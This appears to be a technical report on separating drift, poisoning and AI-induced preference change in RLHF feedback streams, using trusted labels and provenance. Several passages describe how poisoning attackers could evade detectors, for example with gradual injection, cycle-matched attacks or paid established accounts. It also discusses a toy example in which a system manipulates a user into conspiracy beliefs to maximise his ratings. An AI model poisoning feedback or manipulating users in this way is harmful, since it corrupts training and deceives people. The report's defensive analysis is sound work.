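# Using trusted data and provenance to tell changing preferences from poisoned feedback

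## The problem and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Feedback keeps arriving after the first round, and sometimes it shifts. People may have changed their minds, somebody may be submitting false votes, or the system itself may have changed what its users want. Each cause calls for a different repair, and the causes can be hard to distinguish using only the votes.

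### How comparisons train a model

The basic unit of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which a person picks one of two answers to a prompt. Paid annotators make many of these choices, but ordinary users make them too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a ChatGPT screen that asks a user to choose between two answers. Users also give cruder signals, such as the "Love" reactions they attach to Meta AI's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from these reactions, which about 0.1% of messages receive. The developers applied no major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data. Feedback like this forms an untrusted stream, meaning a large body of unverified feedback of which some unknown part is corrupt.

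To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, a single number for each answer, and σ converts the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. People are equally likely to pick either answer if the rewards are equal, and they pick the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1. Nobody observes r directly, so a neural network called the reward model estimates it. Training adjusts the network to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

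A small majority in the votes can produce a large bias in the model's behaviour. Suppose 58% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. The formula then puts the reward gap at ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A simple way to use a reward model is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, as *Peering Through Preferences* does (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). When two answers differ only in length, this procedure always keeps the shorter one, although 42% of people preferred the longer. Full RLHF usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

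Developers repeat this process as new votes come in. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mixes new comparisons with existing ones, trains new reward models on the mixture, and uses those to train new language models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a weekly schedule for this. In the version that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) calls periodic RLHF, each round restarts from the same model and trains on all the data gathered so far. Shorter periods give better results but take more computation. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta took a social chatbot through 15 versions. They found signals from live users noisy even after extensive filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators' comparisons.

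Retraining closes a loop. This week's votes shape the model whose answers people will be comparing next week.

### The running example

An assistant might receive 20,000 comparisons a week from an untrusted feed, each between a shorter answer and a longer one. At first people choose the shorter answer 50% of the time, and then the share rises to 58%, which is 1,600 more votes for brevity every week. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise because, if the comparisons are independent, the sampling error on such a share is about a third of a percentage point.

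*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes almost the same puzzle for a single user. An assistant has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads that the user now wants short summaries and no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in morning meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document that the assistant retrieved. The evidence within that one turn is the same in every case.

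**Drift** is a genuine change over time in the preferences of the people a system serves, with the system playing no part in it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, social influence and shifting demographics among the sources of drift. A demographic shift counts as drift if the population the assistant serves has changed, for example because its users are now mostly people reading on phones, but not if a vendor has merely swapped one group of paid raters for another.

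**Poisoning** is the deliberate insertion or alteration of feedback to change what the system learns. Any preference dataset contains ordinary noise from random errors and differences between annotators, whereas a poisoning attacker strategically chooses which comparisons to corrupt (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, 2026). The attacker may need only the voting buttons that every user sees.

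The standard way to write poisoning down is as a mixture:

observed distribution = (1 − ε) × honest distribution + ε × arbitrary distribution.

The contamination rate ε is the share of the untrusted stream that is corrupt. "Arbitrary" means that the attacker can vote in any way, such as at random, always for brevity, or like honest raters except on the questions that matter. In the running example, if honest raters still split evenly and every false vote favours the shorter answer, then 0.58 = (1 − ε) × 0.50 + ε × 1, which gives ε = 0.16, or 3,200 false votes a week. A less one-sided attacker would need more. An attacker who can rewrite stored votes needs only half as many, because flipping 1,600 votes from "longer" to "shorter", or 8% of the stream, also produces 58%. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker can do.

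**AI-induced preference change** is a real change in people's preferences caused by exposure to the AI system. For example, the last release may have given terser answers that users got used to. The votes are honest, as they are under drift, and both causes change the honest distribution in the mixture formula but not ε. Most direct evidence that AI can influence people concerns opinions rather than matters of taste like length. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short AI dialogues cut conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. Such influence is not always bad, as the second result suggests.

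### When only the measurement has changed

Feedback can also shift for more ordinary reasons, which a sensible developer checks early. One is a new rater pool. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, and Anthropic's as largely white, so switching annotator suppliers can change which population gives the feedback.

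The form of the question can also affect the feedback people give. Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 ratings of individual answers and direct choices between the same answers. For human annotators, the ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of comparisons. That figure overstates how often people reversed themselves, because it counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. Still, the annotators tended to rate denser answers higher and to favour accuracy when choosing between two, so switching formats could change the feedback even if nobody's preferences had changed. Length by itself made no discernible difference to their choices. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of decision research to argue that asking people what they prefer helps shape the preference. If so, the distinction between an artefact of the question and a real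 change in preference is less clear.

Which answer pairs raters see also affects the results. Nie and colleagues revised their annotation questions as the product developed, and they filtered pairs by the difference in length between the two answers so that the reward model would not give length too much weight. If a team loosened such a filter, raters would see more pairs with large length differences, and the share choosing "shorter" could change for that reason alone.

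People are also inconsistent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, repeating some cases across three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, more often on the harder ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters who came back after three days picked the same side in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. Random inconsistency moves any share toward 50%, so it cannot explain the running example, where the share started at 50%. Fatigue could explain it, if tired raters stop reading the long answers.

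### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Each cause of changed feedback needs its own remedy, and applying the wrong one causes problems. A developer should respond to drift by discounting old data, to poisoning by distrusting new data, and to AI-induced change by examining the system itself. If only the measurement changed, the developer should fix the form or reweight the raters and leave the rest alone.

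Suppose the 58% is due to poisoning, but the developer mistakes it for drift. Son and colleagues handle drift by giving a comparison from time t the weight γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ lies between 0 and 1, so that older votes count less. Across 20 weeks of equally weighted data, the latest week has 5% of the influence. With weekly steps and γ = 0.8, it has about 20%. If the latest week's votes are the poisoned ones, the weighting has roughly quadrupled the attacker's influence. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, an early treatment of the problem for data streams in general, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) call this forcing a false adaptation. They add that suspicious data also attracts experts' attention, which uses up time and labelling budget even if the experts spot the fakes.

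The opposite mistake is to treat every departure from the old pattern as an attack. A system that does this discards honest votes, never learns that its users' preferences have changed, and stops trusting the raters whose preferences changed first. Tomašev and colleagues explore a related danger in a mathematical model where each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user toward it. In the model, a strong, fixed pull keeps people from adapting when the world changes, which they call value lock-in. The result comes from analysis and simulation, so it shows only a way things could go wrong.

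Hossain and colleagues measured the trade-off between these two mistakes in the memory of personal assistants, using simulated histories. A memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but poisoning succeeded in 51.6% of attempts. Filtering statements by source cut successful poisoning to 20.0%, but the assistant then followed only 74.1% of genuine changes. An assistant with no memory of its user was immune to the attack but followed no genuine changes. These percentages would not carry over to a feed of 20,000 comparisons, but there is no obvious reason why the trade-off would disappear.

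Mistaking AI-induced change for drift is worse in one respect, because the usual remedy for drift reinforces the cause of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy example in which a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it predicts more than two interactions. All of his ratings are sincere, so a filter for dishonest votes would not catch them.

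Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how repeated retraining amplifies a model's influence on behaviour. In the simplest version, the average outcome people produce is αf* + βh, where f* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, h is the deployed model's prediction, and β measures how strongly that prediction feeds back into behaviour. Retraining without any penalty turns a model f into αf* + βf. For β between 0 and 1, the process settles at αf*/(1 − β), so with β = 0.5 the final model predicts twice what people would have done without feedback. For β above 1, the predictions keep growing unless the developer adds a large enough penalty on big predictions. If α, β and f* stay constant, three successive models are enough to work out β. If f* drifts, that calculation no longer isolates β, so a developer can't use it to tell drift apart from the model's own influence.

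A developer who mistakes AI-induced change for poisoning removes sincere raters and leaves the AI's influence in place. One who blames the AI for every change may inspect the model while an attacker's false votes continue into the next round. That developer may also roll back a harmless release or overrule people who simply changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They compare eight ways of deciding whether her earlier or later wishes should count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

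Poisoning and genuine change can also overlap. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can act during a genuine change and slow or prevent the model's adaptation to it. Poisoned votes can also make a model terse, and its users may then come to like terse answers after months of receiving them.

### Four kinds of side information

Some of the ambiguity goes away if the developer has information beyond the votes.

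A **trusted set**, or anchor, is a small collection of labels whose origin and honesty somebody has verified.

A **probe**, or gold question, is a question with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary questions to check the rater. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, filters its human labels partly with this kind of attention check. Keswani and colleagues included two such checks in every session, and 1,227 of their 1,410 participants passed all of them.

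**Rater identity** links each label to the person or account that gave it, so that a developer can see whether 1,600 extra votes came from 1,600 people or from twelve. It is part of provenance, the record of who gave a piece of feedback, when, through which channel, and what anyone has done to it since.

**Timestamps** record when each label arrived. A developer needs them to discount old data, and can also use them to check whether the rise to 58% began before or after a new model, a new supplier of raters or a redesigned voting screen.

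## What an untrusted stream can and cannot show by itself

The rise to 58% in the running example has two simple explanations that produce the same votes. In World A there is no attacker, and each rater's chance of picking the shorter answer has risen from 50% to 58%. In World B honest raters still split evenly, but an attacker who always picks the shorter answer supplies 16% of comparisons, so the mixture formula also gives a pooled share of 58%.

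If the feed records only which answer won, and the comparisons are independent, the votes in both worlds come from the same distribution. Any statistic computed from them therefore also has the same distribution in both worlds. A test that raises a poisoning alarm 90% of the time in World B also raises it 90% of the time in World A, where every alarm is false. Collecting more votes doesn't help, since a million comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the same 58% share. World A includes AI-induced preference change as well as drift, since the votes are honest in both cases.

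### How large a shift contamination can create or hide

Suppose honest raters pick the shorter answer with probability p, and an attacker who always votes for brevity supplies a share ε of the stream. The overall proportion of votes for the shorter answer is then (1 − ε)p + ε, which is ε(1 − p) higher than p. The attacker alone could cause any rise up to that size. If honest preferences haven't changed, a rise from p to q requires the attacker to supply at least (q − p)/(1 − p) of the stream, or 16% for the rise from 50% to 58%. A rise from 90% to 98% would require 80%, so an eight-point shift is much harder to fake when it starts from a large majority.

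An attacker can also hide a real shift. If honest raters' preference for the shorter answer rises to 58% and every false vote favours the longer one, the pooled share stays at 50% when ε is about 13.8%, or roughly 2,760 false votes a week. Alternatively, honest raters may have preferred brevity 58% of the time all along, while an attacker held the share at 50%. The rise would then mark the week the attacker stopped, and a developer who searched the new votes for fakes would find none.

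All of these combinations give the same pooled share:

| Honest raters choosing the shorter answer | False votes in the stream | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | none | 58% |
| 54% | 8.7%, all for the shorter answer | 58% |
| 50% | 16%, all for the shorter answer | 58% |
| 69% | 16%, all for the longer answer | 58% |

Real feeds record more than vote totals, but the extra detail does not remove the ambiguity. Let x be everything the developer records about a comparison, such as the topic, the hour, both texts and the vote. Contamination can explain a change in the distribution of x from P to P′ whenever P′(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) for every x. The attacker can produce that change by drawing false comparisons from (P′ − (1 − ε)P)/ε, which is a valid probability distribution under this condition. This requires good knowledge of the honest stream, and a careless attacker may well leave traces.

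Grouping the votes by account catches some careless attackers. If each account votes ten times, an honest rater with no preference has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the shorter answer every time, so accounts that always pick it stand out. But 16% of users may really have begun to prefer the shorter answer every time, in which case the votes would match those in World B account by account.

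*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 survey, describes Horowitz and Manski's 1995 result that contaminated data still bound a mean if the probability of contamination is below one. For a pooled share q and contamination of at most ε, the honest share lies between (q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1. With q = 58% and ε capped at 16%, the honest share is between 50% and 69%. A cap of 5% narrows the range to between 55.8% and 61.1%. If up to 5% of the earlier weeks' data was also false, the honest share then was at most 52.6%, which is below 55.8%, so the honest share must have risen.

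A conclusion's breakdown point is the level of contamination at which it no longer follows from the data, an idea that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) also traces to Horowitz and Manski. The breakdown point for the conclusion that honest raters now favour brevity is 16% if the attacker can only add votes and 8% if the attacker can rewrite them. A developer can draw this conclusion if they can use evidence other than the votes to justify a cap on ε below the breakdown point.

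Finding the corrupted records wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) considers a randomised trial with yes/no outcomes in which the analyst knows which outcomes are unusable. Even then, the data can only narrow the average treatment effect to an interval as wide as the sum of the two groups' unusable shares. Similarly, a developer who identified 1,600 overwritten votes in one week would still not know what those raters had chosen, so the change since a clean week could lie anywhere in an eight-point range.

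### What drift detectors measure

Engineers have many tools for detecting changes in a stream. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in p(X, y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y. This definition is broader than the one in this report because it covers changes from any cause. A change in the inputs alone is "virtual" drift, which software can detect without labels. A change in p(y|X), the labels people give to the same inputs, is "real" drift, and detecting it usually requires labels. In a preference feed, X is the prompt with its two answers and y is the vote, so detecting a change in preferences usually requires the same votes that may be poisoned.

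*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that monitors that don't use labels can miss such a change altogether when the inputs stay the same. Watching each variable separately may not be enough either. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened the dependence of one variable on another in 20 steps. Two standard measures of distance between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave no alert for either variable, although a classifier's precision fell substantially.

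Most drift detectors that use labels track a model's errors. Korycki and Krawczyk survey the main ones. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a classifier's error rate, and its successor EDDM tracks the distance between consecutive errors, which makes it more responsive to slow changes. ADWIN keeps a window of recent data, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. Many detectors have a warning level, at which the system starts saving recent data to train a replacement model, and a drift level, at which it switches to that model. If the stream is poisoned, the data saved for training include the attacker's votes.

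The rise in the running example is far too large to be sampling error, but a detector that tracks a model's errors could still miss it. If a reward model's guesses are unrelated to length and right half the time before the shift, they will still be right half the time after it. Comparing the shares directly avoids this problem, but this comparison is equally likely to raise an alarm in World A and World B.

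Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, ran the drift detectors DDM, EDDM and ADWIN on network traffic from connected devices while poisoning the training data of five classifiers. EDDM raised the most alarms. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, it raised 13 alarms with no attack, 13 when the attack flipped 40% of labels and 10 when the attack flipped all of them. With the Streaming Random Patches classifier, two baselines without poisoning produced 2 and 13 alarms. These counts support the researchers' conclusion that a drift alarm is not proof of poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues also report that no alarm coincided with a flipped label, which is hard to interpret because the attack flipped every training label at its highest setting.

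### Changes that produce no alarm

Some changes escape detection even with unlimited data. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) studied detectors that compare two windows of time. They proved that such a detector misses a change exactly when, for every pair of windows it compares, every event has the same average probability in both windows. The result assumes that the distance measure can tell any two distributions apart, so these misses result from the choice of windows.

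Which changes escape depends on the windowing scheme:

- If two adjacent windows of length l slide along the stream, the detector misses any pattern that repeats with period l.
- If a sliding window is compared with a fixed reference period, the detector misses a pattern that repeats with the window's length and has the same average as the reference.
- If the reference period keeps growing, a change can escape only inside the initial reference period, and the stream must then stay constant at that period's average.

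Suppose the share of feedback favoring shorter responses were 58% for half of every week and 42% for the other half. A developer who compared each week with the next would see no change, because the weekly average would stay the same. But if the training job happened to draw its data from the 58% half each week, the reward model would learn a preference for brevity that didn't appear in the weekly figures.

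Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic streams of 1,000 points, with sliding windows of 100 points and 500 runs per set-up. They recorded the test's smallest p-value in each stream. For changes that the theory predicted the test would miss, this value was typically between 0.2 and 0.65, far too high to raise an alarm. For the others it was almost always near zero, with one exception among the 25 combinations.

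In pressure data from a water network, a detector using one-day windows flagged weekends, while one using one-week windows did not flag the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak. A preference feed probably has a weekly cycle too, if different people use the assistant at work and at home. Matching the window length to this cycle would prevent false alarms, but it would also let through an attacker who followed the same cycle.

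Combining detectors with different windows shrinks the gap, and Hinder and colleagues state that detectors that look for any change within a single block of data don't have this gap. They also warn that these evasive patterns may be numerically unstable. Even a better detector shows only that the distribution changed.

### A detector built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that responds to real drift and ignores poisoning. They distinguish attacks by how coherent the false data are. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker scatters individual corrupted examples through the stream, such as by flipping labels. This mostly slows the model's adaptation or makes it fit noise, and outlier filters may catch some of it. In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a coherent pattern, as 3,200 votes for brevity would. These attacks are more damaging because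 outlier filters tend to miss such a pattern.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a layer of hidden units. For each example it computes a reconstruction error,

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where x holds the features, y encodes the label, and x̃ and ỹ are the network's reconstructions of them. The detector averages R over small batches of 25 to 100 examples and fits a trend line to the recent averages. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one trend helps to forecast the next, and signals drift if it doesn't.

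Two additions make the network resistant to poisoning. A robust form of gradient descent limits how far examples with extreme losses can move the network's weights, and gates switch off inputs that a built-in noise model marks as corrupt.

The experiments used 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. Six came from artificial generators with known or controlled drift, and six were real datasets, including protein structures, particle physics and network intrusions. No public benchmark of poisoned streams existed, so Korycki and Krawczyk made the attacks themselves. They flipped 5% to 25% of labels at random for scattered poisoning, and injected 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each for coherent poisoning. To compare their detector with five others, they used each one to trigger adaptation in the same decision tree and measured how well the tree performed.

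Their robustness measure needs a caution. They define Relative Loss of Robustness as (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀, where M₀ is performance on the clean stream and Mₗ is performance at attack level l, and they average it over the levels. A low value should then be good. But they rank the highest values as best, and those belong to the detector whose accuracy held up best under attack. The numbers make sense only as the share of performance that each method kept. Read that way, the averages over the 12 streams are:

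| Attack | Labels available | Robust detector | Best rival (WSTD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered false labels | all | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Coherent false concepts | all | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Scattered false labels | 5–30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Coherent false concepts | 5–30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

WSTD applies a rank test to recent and older results. The robust detector ranked first on every stream in all four conditions. Across runs with full and sparse labels, the network averaged 0.70 under coherent attacks with its two additions and 0.35 without them. The noise gates helped more against coherent attacks, and the robust gradient helped more against scattered ones.

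This is good evidence that the tree kept working under the attacks built for the experiments. It is weaker evidence that the detector can tell drift from poisoning, because the experiments measured the tree's performance and did not test whether the detector could identify the cause of a change. The coherent attacks were also small. Their 100 concepts of 250 examples each total 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream tested.

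To separate real drift from attacks, Korycki and Krawczyk explicitly assume that drift becomes increasingly present as the stream goes on, while attacks come periodically and make up a small part of the data. These assumptions are reasonable for an attacker in a hurry, but a patient one could add 320 false votes in the first week, 640 in the second, and so on, reaching 3,200 in the tenth. The pooled share would climb smoothly from 50% to 58% and stay there, as the assumptions say real drift should. Honest change can also break the assumptions, for example if the first people to prefer short answers are a small group who use the assistant only at weekends.

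### Recent methods that claim to need no trusted data

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Warren, 2025) proves that effectively poisoning a dataset makes the attack detectable. The intuition is that an attack can work only if the poisoned distribution is statistically related to the clean one. But when preferences may have drifted, nobody knows this week's clean distribution, so the proof is not the direct counterexample to the two worlds that it appears to be. Warren also acknowledges that assumptions about how poison affects a model may be unavoidable.

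Many defences assume instead that most participants are honest. Several come from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates rather than their data. *FedNIA* (2025) explicitly requires malicious participants to be a minority, and *FedUP* (2025) notes that existing detection methods fail when malicious participants are the majority. *GShield* (2025) claims to need no clean auxiliary data, but it judges updates against a learned benign profile. For recommendation systems, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) proposes to find corrupted users while learning preferences, and it also assumes they are a minority.

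World B easily satisfies the assumption of an honest majority, since 84% of its votes are honest. But an honest majority helps only if honest participants resemble one another and attackers look different. When each account votes only once, there are no voting patterns to compare, and during a real change in preferences, the early adopters are the ones who look different.

A method can also limit the damage without identifying anyone. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, its method can calculate before training how far flipping each vote would move the training gradient. It then removes or down-weights the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, where K is a cap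 on the number of flipped votes.

The calculation does not depend on which way the vote went, so it treats honest and false votes on the same pair identically. If the model's features capture length, the method could discard many of the comparisons that are most informative about brevity, even without an attack. Yang and colleagues measure success by how close the result is to what training on a fixed clean dataset would have produced, so the problem they solve does not include drift. The developer must also supply K, the cap on contamination, which cannot be determined from the votes. In the running example, K would have to be at least 1,600.

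Bayram and Cordy (2026) make the closest attempt at the full problem in *Feature-Context Consistency*. They look for fraudulent accounts in a network, such as phishing wallets on Ethereum or banned users on Reddit. They reason that a genuine account resembles the accounts it deals with because repeated contact shapes both. When behaviour drifts, a genuine account and its neighbours tend to change together, whereas a newly injected account has no such history. The detector scores how much an account's neighbourhood helps explain its features and flags those below a threshold.

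The method trained without examples of fraud and separated genuine from fraudulent accounts well on four kinds of simulated attack, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). After 20 steps of simulated drift, it wrongly flagged 6.1% of genuine Ethereum wallets and 7.1% of genuine Reddit users, close to the 5% target. A version that ignored the neighbours wrongly flagged 89–100% of genuine accounts.

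This method relies on knowing who has dealt with whom, which a bare stream of votes doesn't show. A preference feed may have nothing comparable if its raters never interact. Bayram and Cordy also found that an account with genuine features and genuine neighbours consistently evades the method. An attacker who pays established users to vote for brevity would be using such accounts. Their guarantee covers only smooth drift, so it doesn't apply to a sudden honest change, such as one that might follow a redesign of the app.

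Training the detector also relies on a weak kind of trusted set: a pool of accounts presumed legitimate, in practice those with no abuse report after a waiting period. When Bayram and Cordy let fraudulent accounts make up as much as 10% of this pool, false alarms stayed within the target. But on the Ethereum data, detection of attackers who had linked themselves to well-connected genuine wallets fell from 96.8% to 39.0%.

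## How many trusted labels are needed

The number of trusted labels needed depends on what the developer wants to do with them. A handful of verified labels can be enough to choose between very different explanations. Sorting good items from bad when most raters are unreliable may take a few hundred ratings from the developer, regardless of the number of items. Measuring a shift of eight percentage points takes about 140 people who answer twice, or more than 1,200 who answer once.

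### Choosing among a few explanations

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning, which uses a few verified examples to help learn from mostly unreliable data. In the paper's model, the verified examples and a fraction α of a large dataset come from the distribution of interest, so the dataset's contamination rate is 1 − α. The rest of the dataset can be anything, including points that an adversary chose after seeing the honest ones.

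If only half the data are honest, the other half could be an exact copy of the honest half with every value moved up by ten. No method can tell from the data alone which half is real, but the learner can write down two candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth. The list gets longer as the honest share α shrinks. For estimating an average, about 1/α candidates are enough, because a fake group needs roughly as many points as the honest group to look equally credible. The learner can then use the verified points to pick the right candidate.

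This last step takes few points if the candidates are easy to tell apart. Suppose each verified point has a fixed chance of counting against a wrong candidate. The probability that a given wrong candidate still looks best then shrinks exponentially with the number of points, k. With m candidates, the total risk of error is at most about m × e^(−ck), where c measures how different the candidates are, so k = ln(m/0.05)/c points are enough to keep the risk to about 5%. Going from 2 candidates to 1,000 multiplies this number by only 2.7. This is why Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) verified points to be enough, and they prove that one point is enough for some problems.

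In the running example, the list has two entries, World A (an honest share of 58%) and World B (50%). Here c is tiny because a single trusted vote is almost equally likely under both explanations. It takes about 420 trusted votes from the current week to choose the right explanation 95% of the time, whichever one is true. If the honest shares were 5% and 95%, one vote would give the same accuracy.

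The verified labels must also come from the current target distribution. Suppose the developer verified 420 labels last spring, when people split evenly. Those labels would still give an estimate of about 50% even if everybody's taste had since changed, and the developer would mistake honest users for attackers. A larger set of labels from last spring would only make the developer more confident in the outdated estimate.

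Charikar and colleagues note that untrusted data can reduce the need for trusted data only if a significant share of the untrusted data is honest. Even then, their general guarantee is too loose to help estimate a single percentage. When at least 51% of the data are honest, their method can return one answer instead of a list, but its error bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the data. For an evenly split yes/no vote, the standard deviation is 50 points, while the shift in question is eight points.

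Semi-verified learning has more to offer when there are many things to learn at once. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, imagine a market research dataset in which each customer rated r randomly chosen products. A company wants to know what full-time students like, but nobody recorded who was a student. It can hire some students to rate a random selection of products and combine their answers with the old dataset. The number of products the students must rate doesn't grow with the size of the catalogue, and the method works even if everyone else in the dataset is malicious. The condition is

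α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r,

where α is the students' share of the dataset and p is the chance that a student's rating departs from the students' true preference. If p is 0 and each customer rated ten products, students need to be only one customer in 1,024. At or below the threshold, the other customers can arrange their ratings so that the dataset contains no information at all.

The same formula shows that having more votes from each person lowers the honest share needed. Suppose 58% of honest raters pick the shorter answer, so p = 0.42. With one vote per person, the honest share must exceed 86.2%, which matches the earlier limit of 13.8% false votes. With ten independent votes per person, it need only exceed 23%, because attackers must imitate honest patterns across all ten votes.

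These thresholds describe what is possible with almost unlimited data. The theorem needs on the order of n^r reviewers for n products and r ratings per reviewer. With 1,000 products, that is a million reviewers at two ratings each and 10^30 at ten. The "constant" number of verified answers can also be large, because for the fast algorithm it grows as 2^(2r), which is over a million at r = 10. Meister and Valiant show that a number roughly proportional to r would be enough, but only with a much slower method.

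### Curating items when most raters are unreliable

A developer may instead want to pick the best items from a large pool, such as answers to use as training examples. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study this task in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, using a crowd of raters of whom an unknown share are reliable. The others may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable raters behave. A manager wants to find the top fraction β of the pool and can rate some items personally.

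Up to a logarithmic factor, the manager needs on the order of

1/(βε²)

ratings. Here ε is the error the manager tolerates, meaning how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall below that of the true best ones. It is not the contamination rate. To find the top half of a pool with an error of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives 200 ratings, leaving out constants and the logarithm. The figure is the same for a thousand items and for ten million.

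The number of ratings the manager needs doesn't depend on the number of items, because the manager uses them to check raters. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a share α of the crowd, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, so the manager again chooses from a short list. The manager compares each cluster's opinions with a random sample of their own ratings and keeps the cluster that agrees best. Steinhardt and colleagues also prove that when α is no larger than β, every method needs at least about 1/(βε²) ratings, because the task is then at least as hard as telling slightly biased coins apart.

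The manager still needs to rate some items personally if fewer than half the raters are reliable. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest, and an attacker controls another 40. The attacker has them copy the honest raters' behaviour with the items shuffled, so the fake group gives item 31 the ratings that the honest group gives item 7. The two groups then have the same internal agreement, spread of scores and rate of apparent mistakes. Nothing in the ratings favours one group over the other, and more ratings from either would not help. The manager can distinguish the groups by personally rating items 7 and 31.

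Keeping the manager's workload small requires many ratings from the crowd. Under the theorem, each rater must supply about 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings when there are as many items as raters. With half the raters reliable and the same β and ε as above, that is 160,000 ratings per person, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say this part of the result is probably not optimal.

The method's definition of "reliable" is a bigger problem when preferences can change. Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but they must rank items in roughly the same order as the manager and make independent errors. If users have come to like short answers and the manager has not, the method treats honest users as unreliable. It recovers the manager's taste. This is useful for curating a dataset to a fixed standard, but it can't show whether users' tastes have changed.

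### Measuring a shift

To determine what caused the rise to 58%, the developer needs to know how much honest preferences changed. Suppose the developer collects n independent trusted votes before the rise and another n after it. If each vote in a group favors the shorter answer with probability p, the share of votes for the shorter answer in that group has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 0.25/n. The difference between the two groups' shares therefore has a variance of at most 0.5/n.

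A test at the usual 5% significance level reports a shift when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a real shift 80% of the time, the shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Writing κ for the size of the shift gives

κ = 2.80 × √(0.5/n), and therefore n ≈ 3.92/κ².

With κ = 0.08, the developer needs about 613 trusted labels before and 613 after. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general version, in which the two groups may have different variances. Using the exact variance at 58% lowers the answer only to about 605. Because κ is squared, small shifts are expensive:

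| Honest shift | Trusted labels needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 153 |
| 8 points | 613 |
| 4 points | 2,453 |
| 2 points | 9,811 |
| 1 point | 39,245 |

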